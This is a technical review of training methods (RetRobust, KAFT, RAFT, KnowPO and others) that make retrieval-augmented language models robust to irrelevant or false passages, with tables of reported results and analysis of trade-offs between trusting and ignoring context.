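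Noise can matter much more for an agent that runs its own searches. *RAGShaper* (2026) trained such an agent on synthetic tasks with specially made distractors. Without the distractors, its average exact match fell from 48.8% to 33.8%. The comparison also removed a step that injected noise while the training demonstrations were produced, so the agent may have lost examples of how to recover from a bad search as well as the distractors.

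### Errors that are not copying

Yoran and colleagues also examined why irrelevant passages cause errors. They checked by hand 240 questions that the prompted model answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a low-ranked or random one. In 73% of cases, the passage had led to a real error. In the rest, either the new answer was acceptable or the model had originally reached the right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning.

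On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the low-ranked cases but only 37% of the random ones. Copying can therefore explain most of the harm from low-ranked passages, many of which are near misses, but much less of the harm from random ones. In most of the random cases, the model's wrong answer wasn't in the passage. Pandey later found a similar pattern in small models.

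When a question needed several searches, bad passages could also cause errors in the follow-up questions that the model asked itself. On StrategyQA with low-ranked passages, 77% of the errors were in these follow-up questions. On 2WikiMQA, 68% of the errors with low-ranked passages were in the intermediate answers, but with random passages 60% were in the follow-up questions.

The model sometimes failed to reach a final answer within five steps. With top results, this happened on 0.4% of 2WikiMQA questions and 1.2% of StrategyQA questions. With random passages, it happened on 37.0% and 34.4%, usually because the model kept repeating itself. A large part of the drop on these datasets may therefore have little to do with trust in the retrieved text. Training on the mixture could help just by showing the model how to continue after an unhelpful search, which the explanation based on copying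 leaves out.

### Filtering passages instead

A developer who can't train the reader can try to reject bad passages after the reader answers. Yoran and colleagues did this with an entailment model of only 407 million parameters, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The reader answers once with the passage and once without it. The entailment model then checks whether the passage supports the question and answer together. If it gives this a probability below 50%, the system uses the answer produced without the passage. For a question with several steps, the passages have to support every step.

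In the General Hospital example, the passage about Jason Gerhardt does not support the claim that Steve Burton plays Jason, so the system should fall back on the answer it gave without the passage. The table shows how the filter affects the prompted model. Scores are exact match, except on 2WikiMQA, where partly matching answers also get credit.

| Dataset | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random | Random, filtered |
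|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0% | 53.1% | 39.0% | 17.5% | 32.0% |
| StrategyQA | 65.6% | 59.6% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 65.6% |

The filter removed almost all the harm from random passages, and on StrategyQA it also removed the harm from top results. But on 2WikiMQA it reduced the gain from retrieval by two-thirds, from 21.1 points to 7.0. The model trained on the mixture scored 66.9% on 2WikiMQA.

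To find out why the filter rejected useful passages, Yoran and colleagues checked 25 examples per dataset in which the entailment model had given the passage a low support score but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the reasoning was correct but the passage did not directly support it, partly because models can combine a passage with stored knowledge. A filter that requires full support from the passage can reject answers reached this way. Even a more accurate filter would accept a false answer that a false passage fully supports.

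### New questions and new domains

Most of these tests used new questions from the same datasets as the training examples. In one exception, Yoran and colleagues trained on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested on Bamboogle, which has 120 questions that combine several facts, and Fermi, which has 286 estimation problems, such as how many high fives the basketball player LeBron James has given or received.

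With random passages on Bamboogle, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6% and the model trained on top results scored 38.4%, so the protection seems to have extended to this dataset. But the untrained model scored 47.4% with no passage, and its best version with top results scored 68.9%, compared with 64.7% for the mixture-trained model. On Fermi, the mixture-trained model scored 27.6% with random passages, slightly below the 29.3% scored by the model trained and tested without passages. Training may have weakened some general ability that the model needed for unfamiliar questions.

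*Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the published RetRobust model on seven datasets. Its average accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 59.9% for the chat version of Llama-2-13B without RetRobust's training. RetRobust was slightly better on two datasets, including TriviaQA, but much worse on others. The test supplied five documents per question, whereas RetRobust had trained with one, and the two models started from different versions of Llama 2. Unfamiliar subject matter can't fully explain RetRobust's lower average, because it also did worse on Natural Questions, the dataset it had trained on.

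Training with distracting passages seems to transfer between similar sets of questions. Amiraz and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question. One version was given ordinary search results, and the other the most distracting passages they could find. On TriviaQA questions where no passage contained the answer, the version trained on search results scored 56.8% and the version trained on distracting passages scored 68.9%, compared with 39.8% before training. When a passage did contain the answer, the two versions scored almost the same (87.1% and 87.0%). However, the distracting passages were chosen to mislead, and both datasets ask for short facts found in Wikipedia.

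Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on general questions with five documents each, and in some versions replaced the least relevant documents with random ones. They tested it on medical research, technical support and finance. The first column of figures below is the average score with normal search results, as judged by another language model. The second is the share of that performance that remained after random documents replaced four of the five. The last column multiplies the two to give a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper.

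| Training | Score with normal results | Share kept with random documents | Estimated score with random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Short reference answers | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Short reference answers, random documents added | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Answers written by a larger model | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Answers written by a larger model, random documents added | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

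Resistance to random documents carried over to the new domains, where both versions trained with them kept a larger share of their performance. But the version trained on short answers was less accurate than the untrained model, even with random documents in the prompt. Misrahi and colleagues suggest that short reference answers push a model away from its usual way of answering, which hurts it on questions that need an explanation. Training instead on answers that Mistral-7B wrote after reading the same documents raised accuracy and made the benefit of random documents clearer.

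The resistance also depended on the kind of noise. When the researchers supplied 20 search results instead of five, the model trained on Mistral's answers kept 96% of its performance in the new domains, while the version that had also trained with random documents kept 91%. The extra results came from further down the same search list, so they were probably closer to the topic than random documents.

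## Choosing the target answer when a passage is bad: the KAFT experiment

Yoran and colleagues trained their model to give the true answer whichever passage it received, but other targets are possible. If the passage is useless, the model can be trained to give the answer it would have given on its own, or to say that it doesn't know. If the passage is false, the target can be either the true answer or the false one in the passage. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method built around this choice, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), and tested it on two families of Google models, T5 and PaLM.

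### An order of priority

KAFT aims to make a model use its sources in a fixed order:

$$\text{relevant passage} > \text{stored knowledge} > \text{irrelevant passage}$$

A passage is relevant if it entails an answer to the question. Passages that share the question's topic but don't entail an answer count as irrelevant, as do random ones. A false passage counts as relevant because it entails an answer, even though that answer is wrong.

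Two equations turn this order into training targets. *M* is the original model, *M′* the fine-tuned one, *q* the question, *c* the passage and *a* the answer that the passage supports. The label *r* is 1 for a relevant passage and 0 for an irrelevant one:

$$r = 1: \quad M'(c + q) = a$$

$$r = 0: \quad M'(c + q) = M(q)$$

The model should give the passage's answer when the passage is relevant, and otherwise give whatever the original model outputs with no passage, even if that answer is wrong. The input does not include *r*, so the model has to judge relevance from the text.

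One training question asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve their alliance. The method has four types of example, shown here for that question:

| Passage | Target answer | Label added to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| True: the officials met in Hungary | Hungary | from context |
| Altered: the officials met in Russia | Russia | from context |
| Irrelevant | The model's closed-book answer | irrelevant context |
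| None | The model's closed-book answer | empty context |

The label lets a user see whether an answer came from the passage or from stored knowledge.

Li and colleagues made the altered passages by prompting T5 to play a game of writing fake answers, then replacing every mention of the real answer with the fake one. They collected the closed-book answers by prompting each model with worked examples, including some refusals, so that it would decline questions it couldn't answer. When a model declined, the target became "unsure". Closed-book answers differ between models, so every model needs its own training set. According to the sampling weights in the paper's appendix, about 49% of the examples had true, relevant passages, 5% had altered ones, and 46% had irrelevant passages or none.

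### Why the true answer can be the wrong target

RetRobust dropped questions that a stronger model couldn't answer, because training a model to give the true answer when the passage is useless can reward guessing. Such examples can also teach the model to ignore useful passages. If the target answer is neither in the passage nor in what the model already knows, the model can lower its loss only by memorizing the answer to that question, and it may then answer from the question alone even when the passage is useful.

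Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives its closed-book answer a probability of 0.5 without a passage but 0.2 when an irrelevant passage distracts it. If that answer is the target, the loss is 1.61 (−log 0.2), and ignoring the passage lowers it to 0.69. If the target is instead a true answer that the model doesn't know, with a probability of 0.01 with or without the passage, ignoring the passage leaves the loss at 4.61, so the example teaches the model nothing about relevance.

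The same problem arises when a passage only looks relevant. The passages in TriviaQA come from a search system, and a passage can contain the right name without supporting it as the answer. Li and colleagues compared four training sets with decreasing amounts of this noise, none of which included altered passages. The table shows how often the model trained on each set followed an altered passage.

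| Training set | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| True answer as the target, whatever the passage | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT targets, passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer | 20% | 51% |
| KAFT targets, stricter test of relevance | 33% | 54% |
| KAFT targets, TriviaQA removed | 52% | 69% |

Cleaner training data more than tripled PaLM's figure without a single false passage, though removing TriviaQA also changed the mix of questions.

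Like RetRobust's filter, KAFT's sampling favors questions the model can answer from stored knowledge. In about 70% of KAFT's examples with an irrelevant passage or no passage, the model's closed-book answer was correct, so the two possible targets were the same.

Goyal and colleagues described the risk that a model that can answer without the passage may learn to rely less on passages. Closed-book targets carry this risk. KAFT's altered passages encourage the model to rely on passages more, because stored knowledge gives the wrong target in those examples.

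By this reasoning, the main pairings should have the following effects:

| Passage | Target answer | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | True answer that the model doesn't know | More trust |
| False | The passage's false answer | More trust, even against stored knowledge |
| False | True answer | Less trust, or selective trust if the model can detect the error |
| Random or near-miss | Closed-book answer | Selective trust |
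| Random or near-miss | True answer that the model knows | Selective trust |
| Random or near-miss | True answer that the model doesn't know | Guessing, and less trust in all passages |
| Random or near-miss | "I don't know" | Abstaining |

A training set usually mixes several of these, and the result depends on the proportions.

### Results on T5 and PaLM

Li and colleagues measured controllability and robustness. Controllability is how often a model follows an altered passage on questions that all five original models could answer without a passage. Robustness is how often it avoids taking an answer from a near-miss passage. They tested robustness on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD with added questions whose answers aren't in the passage.

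On PaLM 540B, the largest model, KAFT scored 24 times as high on controllability as ordinary fine-tuning, which always used the true answer as the target. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model must have followed at most about 4% of the altered passages after ordinary fine-tuning. On robustness, KAFT scored 6 times as high as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 times as high as the original model. Both kinds of training gave similar accuracy with ordinary passages.

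Ordinary fine-tuning therefore made the model less robust than before, even though its training data contained as many irrelevant passages as KAFT's. This seems to conflict with the RetRobust result, where training on true answers paired with irrelevant passages helped. RetRobust's filter may explain part of the difference. The tests also differed. RetRobust's gains came almost entirely with random passages, while the near misses in SQuAD 2.0 resemble passages that contain an answer.

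In their summary, Li and colleagues rate Longpre and colleagues' swapped-answer training as controllable but not robust. They did not include it as a baseline, but two of their experiments come close. In one, training only on relevant passages reduced robustness more than any other method did. In the other, removing the irrelevant passages from KAFT's data for T5 XXL sharply reduced robustness. Removing the altered passages instead sharply reduced controllability. Adding altered passages reduced robustness only slightly, so a model can learn both behaviors together.

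The models did not simply memorize the altered answers. After training, PaLM 540B's closed-book answers matched them 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% before.

A weakness of the robustness score is that it checks only whether the model's words come from the passage. One question was how British art survived in Normandy, paired with a passage about Norman art in Britain. The model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "stonework or metalwork", taken from the passage. The KAFT model answered "In museums", which counts as a success although nothing supports it.

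Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KnowPO*, reran KAFT on two newer models with a stricter test. Each prompt contained four documents. When the documents were irrelevant, the model had to give its own closed-book answer, not just avoid the documents' words. They also tried their own method, KnowPO, which adds preference training on pairs of good and bad answers. The bad answers either take a wrong name from the documents or ignore a document the model should have used.

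| Model | Training | Followed a conflicting document | Kept its closed-book answer beside irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | None added | 43.5% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2-7B | KAFT | 58.8% | 21.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | KnowPO | 80.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | None added | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | KAFT | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | KnowPO | 76.1% | 44.6% |

KAFT again improved both properties, but irrelevant documents still changed most of the answers. KnowPO had most of its lead over KAFT before preference training. After only the first, supervised stage, Baichuan2-7B scored 71.1% and 36.5%, so the choice of training examples seems to have mattered more than preference training.

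### Training models to abstain

When every answer should rest on a document, as in a tool that explains a company's policies, "I don't know" is the safest target for a useless passage. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain at the right times by giving them each question with two versions of its passage, one with the key fact and one without. For a question about when Massachusetts first required schooling, the second version leaves out the words "in Massachusetts in 1852". The prompt told the models to answer only from the passage. Of 39 models, 35 answered when the fact was missing clearly more often than they abstained when it was present.

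The researchers then trained three models by reinforcement learning. When the passage was sufficient, a correct answer received a reward of +1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. When it was insufficient, abstaining received +1 and any answer −1, even a correct one. The table shows how the mix of sufficient and insufficient passages affected Llama-3.1-8B, tested on questions from SQuAD. The last column is the share of questions on which the model both answered correctly when the passage contained the key fact and abstained when it didn't.

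| Training examples with a sufficient passage | Answered without support | Abstained despite support | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.4% | 6.0% | 39.5% |
| 0% | 2.2% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 9.6% | 15.0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 10.5% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 34.5% | 3.0% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The bottom row is an extreme case of learned trust. Every training passage contained enough information to answer the question, so training never rewarded the model for detecting a missing fact, and the model almost stopped abstaining.

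The bad passages also have to accompany the same kinds of question as the good ones. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with sufficient passages only for questions that combine several facts and insufficient ones only for simple questions. The model then abstained on 61.7% of simple questions whose passages contained the answer, and answered 63.4% of multi-fact questions whose passages did not. It had apparently learned to recognize the type of question. When training included both versions of the passage for each question, these error rates fell to 7.7% and 18.1%. RetRobust avoids this problem by choosing the passage at random for every question. KAFT is more exposed to it, because some of its near misses come with questions that people wrote to be unanswerable.

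Abstaining means losing correct answers that the model could have given from stored knowledge. This benchmark scores such answers as errors when the passage is insufficient, although they are what KAFT aims for. After training on sufficient passages alone, Llama-3.1-8B gave such answers to 52.8% of the harder questions, though some were probably lucky guesses. After balanced training, the figure was 10.4%.

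### When following a false passage counts as success

KAFT's definition of success also includes some wrong answers. One test question asks which rock group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to. The altered passage describes Waters reuniting with his "Rolling Stones bandmates". The KAFT model answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", which counts as a success. The model with ordinary fine-tuning failed by this definition, even though it correctly answered "Pink Floyd".

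Like Longpre and colleagues, Li and colleagues count this as success because a passage should be able to correct outdated facts. With passages from the open web, the same behavior can be over-trust, so KAFT protects against random and near-miss passages but makes false ones more dangerous. Li and colleagues suggest extending KAFT to rank trusted sources above the model's stored knowledge and untrusted ones below it, but they do not test this.

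Developers still train models on the false answer. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) released 99,094 examples with swapped answers to teach models to prefer the passage over their stored knowledge.

### The case for copying more

The opposite concern is that models trust passages too little. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to quote their passages more. They start from a pattern in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the words that the passages don't support. Their analysis covers six models' responses to 839 questions. For an answer *A* that contains a set *F* of copied fragments, they measure copying in two ways:

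$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{f \in F} |f| \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{f \in F} |f|^2$$

Coverage, κ, is the share of the answer that is copied text. Density, δ, squares the length of each copied run, which gives extra weight to long runs. A ten-word answer with copied runs of six and two words has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of (36 + 4) / 10, or 4.

The models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. This is modest evidence that copying prevents errors, since six models can differ in many other ways. The link also follows partly from the definition of "unsupported", because a sentence copied from the passage counts as supported even if it is false.

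The method has two stages:

1. Prompts produce answers made largely of copied text. One prompt has a model pick out relevant sentences and put them in order, another adds short linking phrases, and a third has one model write while another reviews until the answer copies enough.
2. Preference training teaches a smaller model to favor the best of these answers over ordinary ones. Where a dataset supplies a reference answer, the researchers add it to the end of the preferred response and add wrong answers to the rejected copied ones.

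The training set has only 365 questions, and 241 of them come from one part of the faithfulness benchmark FaithEval. In that part, the passages contradict established facts, and the reference answer is the one in the passage. About two-thirds of the questions therefore reward a false answer, as in swapped-answer training.

With true passages, training raised average accuracy across three models from 90.3% to 95.7%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 76.8% to 84.6% on medical questions that experts had found clear. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, probably because no sentence in the passage determined the answer.

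After training, the models followed false passages far more often. The hardest test used questions with several steps and passages in which every step was false. Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 15.5% of the time when a prompt told it to rely strictly on the passage, and 83.5% of the time after training. It could also have chosen "unknown". With true passages for the same type of question, the rate rose only from 90.0% to 94.9%.

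Long and colleagues count all of these as improvements. On FaithEval's false passages, they contrast their best model's 92.8% with GPT-4o's 47.5%, but a developer worried about misinformation would prefer GPT-4o's score. The test prompts told the models to answer from the passage, so the results do not show what the trained models would do if a user asked for the truth. Long and colleagues do acknowledge in their ethics statement that a model trained this way may reproduce incorrect sources word for word.

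### Does faithfulness training make models more gullible?

Training can make a model more likely to give a false passage's answer, even when the training data contains no false passages. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained four models on a balanced mix of sufficient and insufficient passages from ordinary datasets. They then tested the models on separate questions, using true and false versions of each passage. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer.

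| Model | True passage, before | True passage, after | False passage, before | False passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 85.8% | 29.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 85.7% | 18.2% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.6% | 81.3% | 36.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 76.6% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 41.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained about 1 point with true passages and 17 with false ones. The smaller Llama gained 28 points with each kind, and the Qwen models changed little. So only some of the models showed the side effect. Here too, the prompt included an instruction to use only the passage.

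KnowPO also reports that, before training, Baichuan2-7B was less likely to follow a conflicting document when it was confident in its own answer. Training made its confidence matter much less, which weakens the protection that stored knowledge gives against false passages.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a trade-off when they varied the ratio between two kinds of preference pair, those that train a model to use relevant documents and those that train it to ignore irrelevant ones. More of the first kind made Baichuan2-7B follow documents more but resist noise less, and more of the second kind did the reverse. They settled on equal numbers. The model also learned to prefer long answers when the closed-book answers in the training pairs were longer than the answers from documents, and the share of conflicting documents it followed dropped from 80.6% to 54.5%.

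Some training methods reportedly cause no loss of knowledge. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and finds that closed-book accuracy stays about the same. But a closed-book test includes no passage, so it can't show whether the model would still use its knowledge when given a false passage. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) uses a more informative test, scoring the same model once with only correct passages and once with only wrong ones.

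Another possibility is to leave the choice to the user's instruction. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, do this without any training, by adjusting the probability of each candidate token *v* as the model writes:

$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v) \left( \frac{p_{\text{passage}}(v)}{p_{\text{memory}}(v)} \right)^{\lambda}$$

The same model produces the three probabilities on the right, one with the ordinary prompt, one with an instruction to follow the passage, and one with no passage. A positive λ favors the passage and a negative one favors stored knowledge. The method starts with a 90% preference for the passage if the user asks for an answer strictly from it, and 30% if the user asks for the truth and warns that the passage may mislead. It then adjusts this preference according to the model's confidence in each source, and intervenes only where the two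 sources disagree.

When the passages were false and the models were asked for the truth, accuracy was up to 65.4 points higher than with ordinary retrieval, and the models still followed passages when told to. The method runs the model several times for each answer. It also depends on the model's stored knowledge being right, so a confident but outdated memory could override a passage that corrects it.

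## How much noise to add: the RAFT recipe

Yoran and colleagues compared RetRobust's equal three-way mixture only with training on top results or on no passages, so their results don't show whether another mixture would work better. A developer who adds noise has to choose how often to leave out the gold passage, how many useless passages to add, and where in the prompt to put them. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested the first two choices in *RAFT*. Their method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, prepares a model to answer questions about one fixed collection of documents, such as a company's files or the documentation for a software library.

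### What a training example contains

Each example has a question *Q*, several passages and a target answer *A\**. In a share *P* of the examples, the passages include the gold passage *D\** along with distractors *D₁* to *Dₖ*, which don't help to answer the question. The other examples contain only distractors:

$$P: \quad Q + D^* + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

$$1 - P: \quad Q + D_1 + \dots + D_k \rightarrow A^*$$

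The target answer includes written reasoning that quotes the passages. For example, one question asks which city is home to the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. One passage links the family to the Oberoi Group, another says the group's head office is in Delhi, and a third describes a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta. The target answer quotes the first two passages, marks where each quotation begins and ends, and concludes "Delhi". GPT-4 wrote such answers when given the question, the passages and the correct answer.

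Leaving out the gold passage trains the model to answer from memory, as in RetRobust, and Zhang, Patil and colleagues intend the model to memorize part of the collection this way. Placing distractors beside a gold passage trains the model to find the useful text among similar passages. Quoting trains it to base each step of its reasoning on words in the prompt.

Two of these settings conflict. The formula keeps the same target answer when the gold passage is missing, so the model may learn to quote a passage it cannot see. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version that avoids this. The prompt contains the gold passage and three distractors in 70% of its examples, and four distractors in the other 30%. GPT-4o-mini writes the target answers using only the supplied passages, and notes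 when they don't settle the question. The examples without the gold passage then train the model to abstain instead of recalling an answer.

### Results by dataset

Zhang, Patil and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on five datasets. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The other three contain requests for working code that calls a software library. All figures are percentages.

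| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with passages | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned and tested without passages | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuned without passages, tested with them | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT without written reasoning | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
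| GPT-3.5, with passages | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

RAFT beat both fine-tuned baselines on every dataset, though by no more than 0.3 points on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. Much of its lead over Llama without fine-tuning comes from the form of the answers, since Llama's rarely matched that of the reference answers.

Neither fine-tuned baseline was trained with any passages, so the table does not show that noise helped. Much of the gain depends on the written reasoning. Without it, RAFT scored below the better of the two fine-tuned baselines on PubMedQA, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub.

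### Varying the share and the number

Separate experiments on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA come closer to isolating the effect of noise. Zhang, Patil and colleagues varied the share of training examples that included a gold passage, and the best share was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. They suggest 80%, which was not the best share for any of the three datasets.

Every test prompt in this experiment contained the gold passage and four distractors. If training worked best when it matched the test, including the gold passage in 100% of training examples would have given the best results on all three datasets, but it didn't. One possible explanation is that recall still helps when the gold passage is present, for example when the model has memorized a related fact or would otherwise misread the passage.

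The best number of distractors also varied by dataset. When test prompts contained the retriever's top three passages, training worked best with three distractors beside the gold passage for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA. Training on the gold passage alone did poorly on all three. RAFT's standard setting of four distractors is higher than the best number for any of them.

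### Too little noise and too much

A calculation that is not from the paper shows how the share of training prompts with a gold passage can be too high or too low. Suppose a reader's stored knowledge is right on 40 of 100 questions, and it always answers correctly when it copies from a gold passage but can't tell gold passages from distractors. Training then favors whichever source is right more often. If every training prompt contains a gold passage, the reader learns to copy. If only 20% do, it learns to rely on its memory, which is right 40% of the time.

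The table shows how many of 100 questions each reader would answer correctly with a good search system and with a poor one. The last row is for a reader that can recognize a gold passage and answers from memory when there is none.

| Reader | Search finds the gold passage for 90 questions | Search finds it for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies (too little noise) | 90 | 30 |
| Always recalls (too much noise) | 40 | 40 |
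| Recognizes the gold passage | 94 | 58 |

If the search returns only the passage about the hotel in Jakarta, the copying reader answers "Jakarta", even if it has memorized that the head office is in Delhi. If the recalling reader has memorized the wrong city, it repeats the error even when the search returns the correct passage. In this example, training with too much noise loses 50 correct answers when the search is good, while training with too little loses only 10 when the search is poor.

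The exact share matters less for a reader that can recognize a gold passage, because it can use different sources for different questions.

### Where to put the noise

Search results usually list the best match first, so a model can learn to rely on a passage's position instead of its content. *OpenDecoder* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the order of the training passages as well as their quality. It gives Qwen2.5-3B ten passages and feeds the retriever's relevance scores into the model's attention, so that the model can give less weight to poorly matching passages.

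For what they call robustness training, Mo and colleagues take ten retrieved passages, replace two of the bottom five with irrelevant ones, and shuffle all ten.

The table shows their ablation, which tests the method with parts left out. The scores are F1, averaged over five datasets. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. The middle column of scores uses the same mixture of passages as the robustness training.

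| Training | Normal results | Second half replaced | All ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.7 | 30.6 | 22.8 |
| With relevance scores | 32.7 | 32.8 | 25.7 |
| With robustness training | 34.4 | 33.7 | 27.6 |
| Full method | 34.9 | 34.2 | 27.7 |

The full method improved results even when all ten passages were irrelevant, which never happened in training. But a second experiment suggests that the noise itself contributed little. The average score was 30.1 with the passages in the retriever's order, 32.5 with the order reversed, 33.7 with the passages shuffled, and 34.2 with noise added to the shuffled list. The scores for shuffling alone are identical to the robustness-training scores in the middle column on all five datasets, so the gains attributed to robustness training in the ablation may have come mostly from changing the order.

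### The same method in translation and image captioning

Researchers in machine translation had used a similar method before RetRobust. Some translation systems search a translation memory, a store of earlier translations, and give the closest matches to the model as suggestions. In *Improving Robustness of Retrieval Augmented Translation via Shuffling of Suggestions*, Hoang, Sachan and colleagues (2022) suspected that a model trained only on the best matches would simply copy them, so they drew the training suggestions at random from the top ten.

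The table gives average BLEU scores for English-to-German translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The less relevant suggestions came from other subject areas, such as legal texts for a medical translation.

| Model | Relevant suggestions | Less relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the best matches | 41.3 | 32.9 |
| Trained on random picks from the top ten | 41.2 | 35.3 |

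An ordinary translation model with no suggestions scored 37.6, so the random picks recovered about half of the points lost to poor suggestions and barely lowered the score when suggestions were good. For French, the paper reports a gain of 5.8 points with poor suggestions, but its averages, 44.4 and 49.2, differ by only 4.8.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that the model became more selective, but it seems mostly to have copied less. In legal texts, the share of suggested words that appeared in the translation fell from 17.8% to 17.0% with poor suggestions and from 40.8% to 39.1% with good ones, a relative drop of about 4% in both cases.

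Image captioning shows more clearly why models copy. *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied SmallCap, which describes an image with the help of captions retrieved for it. With four retrieved captions, the words that most of them shared also appeared in the correct caption in 99% of the training examples. Copying those words was therefore almost always right in training, much as copying from a hundred passages was for Chen and colleagues' reader.

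Li, Li and colleagues then drew the training captions at random from the top seven. They measured the results in CIDEr, which scores similarity to captions written by people. With one random caption at test time, the score rose from 73.2 to 98.9, and with the best caption it rose slightly, from 115.1 to 116.0. With four captions, the method helped much less. The score rose from 70.1 to 73.1 with random captions and fell from 120.1 to 119.2 with the best ones.

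More noise had mixed effects. Drawing four captions from the top 50 instead of the top seven raised the score with random captions from 71.0 to 81.2, but lowered it from 36.0 to 33.9 on a set of photographs taken by blind people. In a preliminary test, the researchers tried a fixed mixture inspired by RetRobust. Every prompt contained two top captions, one lower-ranked caption and one irrelevant caption. With random captions at test time, the model trained on this mixture scored 66.7, below the 70.1 of the model trained only on top captions. They think the mixture probably contained too much noise.

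### Noise during pretraining

Fine-tuning comes after a model has acquired most of its stored knowledge. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) added noise earlier, while training small models from scratch on Wikipedia. The models had to fill in missing words in a text using a paraphrase of the complete text, which stood in for a perfect search result. The researchers replaced the paraphrase with a random text 25% of the time in one version and 50% in another.

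The researchers then removed the retrieval component and tested the language model alone. The table shows results for models with 98 million parameters. The score for facts measures how highly the model ranks the correct answer. The score for grammar measures how easily a simple classifier can find the relations between words in the model's internal vectors.

| Pretraining | Stored facts | Understanding of long passages | Grammar |
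|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 53.6 | 46.0 | 78.1 |
| Retrieved text, 50% random | 49.1 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| Retrieved text, 25% random | 48.3 | 40.6 | 79.9 |
| Retrieved text, none random | 41.5 | 37.5 | 80.2 |

Models trained with reliable paraphrases stored fewer facts, probably because they could look the facts up instead. Adding noise made them store more, though their grammar got slightly worse. Raising the noise from zero to 25% recovered over half of the lost score for facts, while raising it from 25% to 50% added less than a point. Understanding of long passages improved more steadily as noise increased.

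If the learned-trust account is right, a model that stores more facts and is trained with less reliable passages should also trust retrieved text less. The experiment doesn't test this, because Samuel and colleagues evaluated the models without retrieved text.

### Is there a best proportion?

One reasonable rule is to train on the kind of noise the model will meet in use. An experiment by Ding and colleagues supports this. They trained Llama-3-8B on gold passages where available, on passages retrieved for other questions, or on the top search result, then tested it with the top five results. Average exact match over four datasets was 46.0% with gold passages, 45.9% with irrelevant ones, and 49.2% with the top result, which is the closest of the three to normal use.

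But Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG-RL* that matching the number of distractors in training to the number at test time can be worse than training on a wider range. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and cite the passages it used. Every prompt contained all the gold passages, and only the number of distractors varied. The table shows combined F1 scores for answers and citations on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions.

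| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested with gold passages only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.6 | 48.2 |
| Always as many as in the test with distractors | 46.2 | 60.9 |
| Spread evenly from few to many | 51.1 | 66.9 |
| Half the prompts with the fewest, half with the most | 54.5 | 72.4 |

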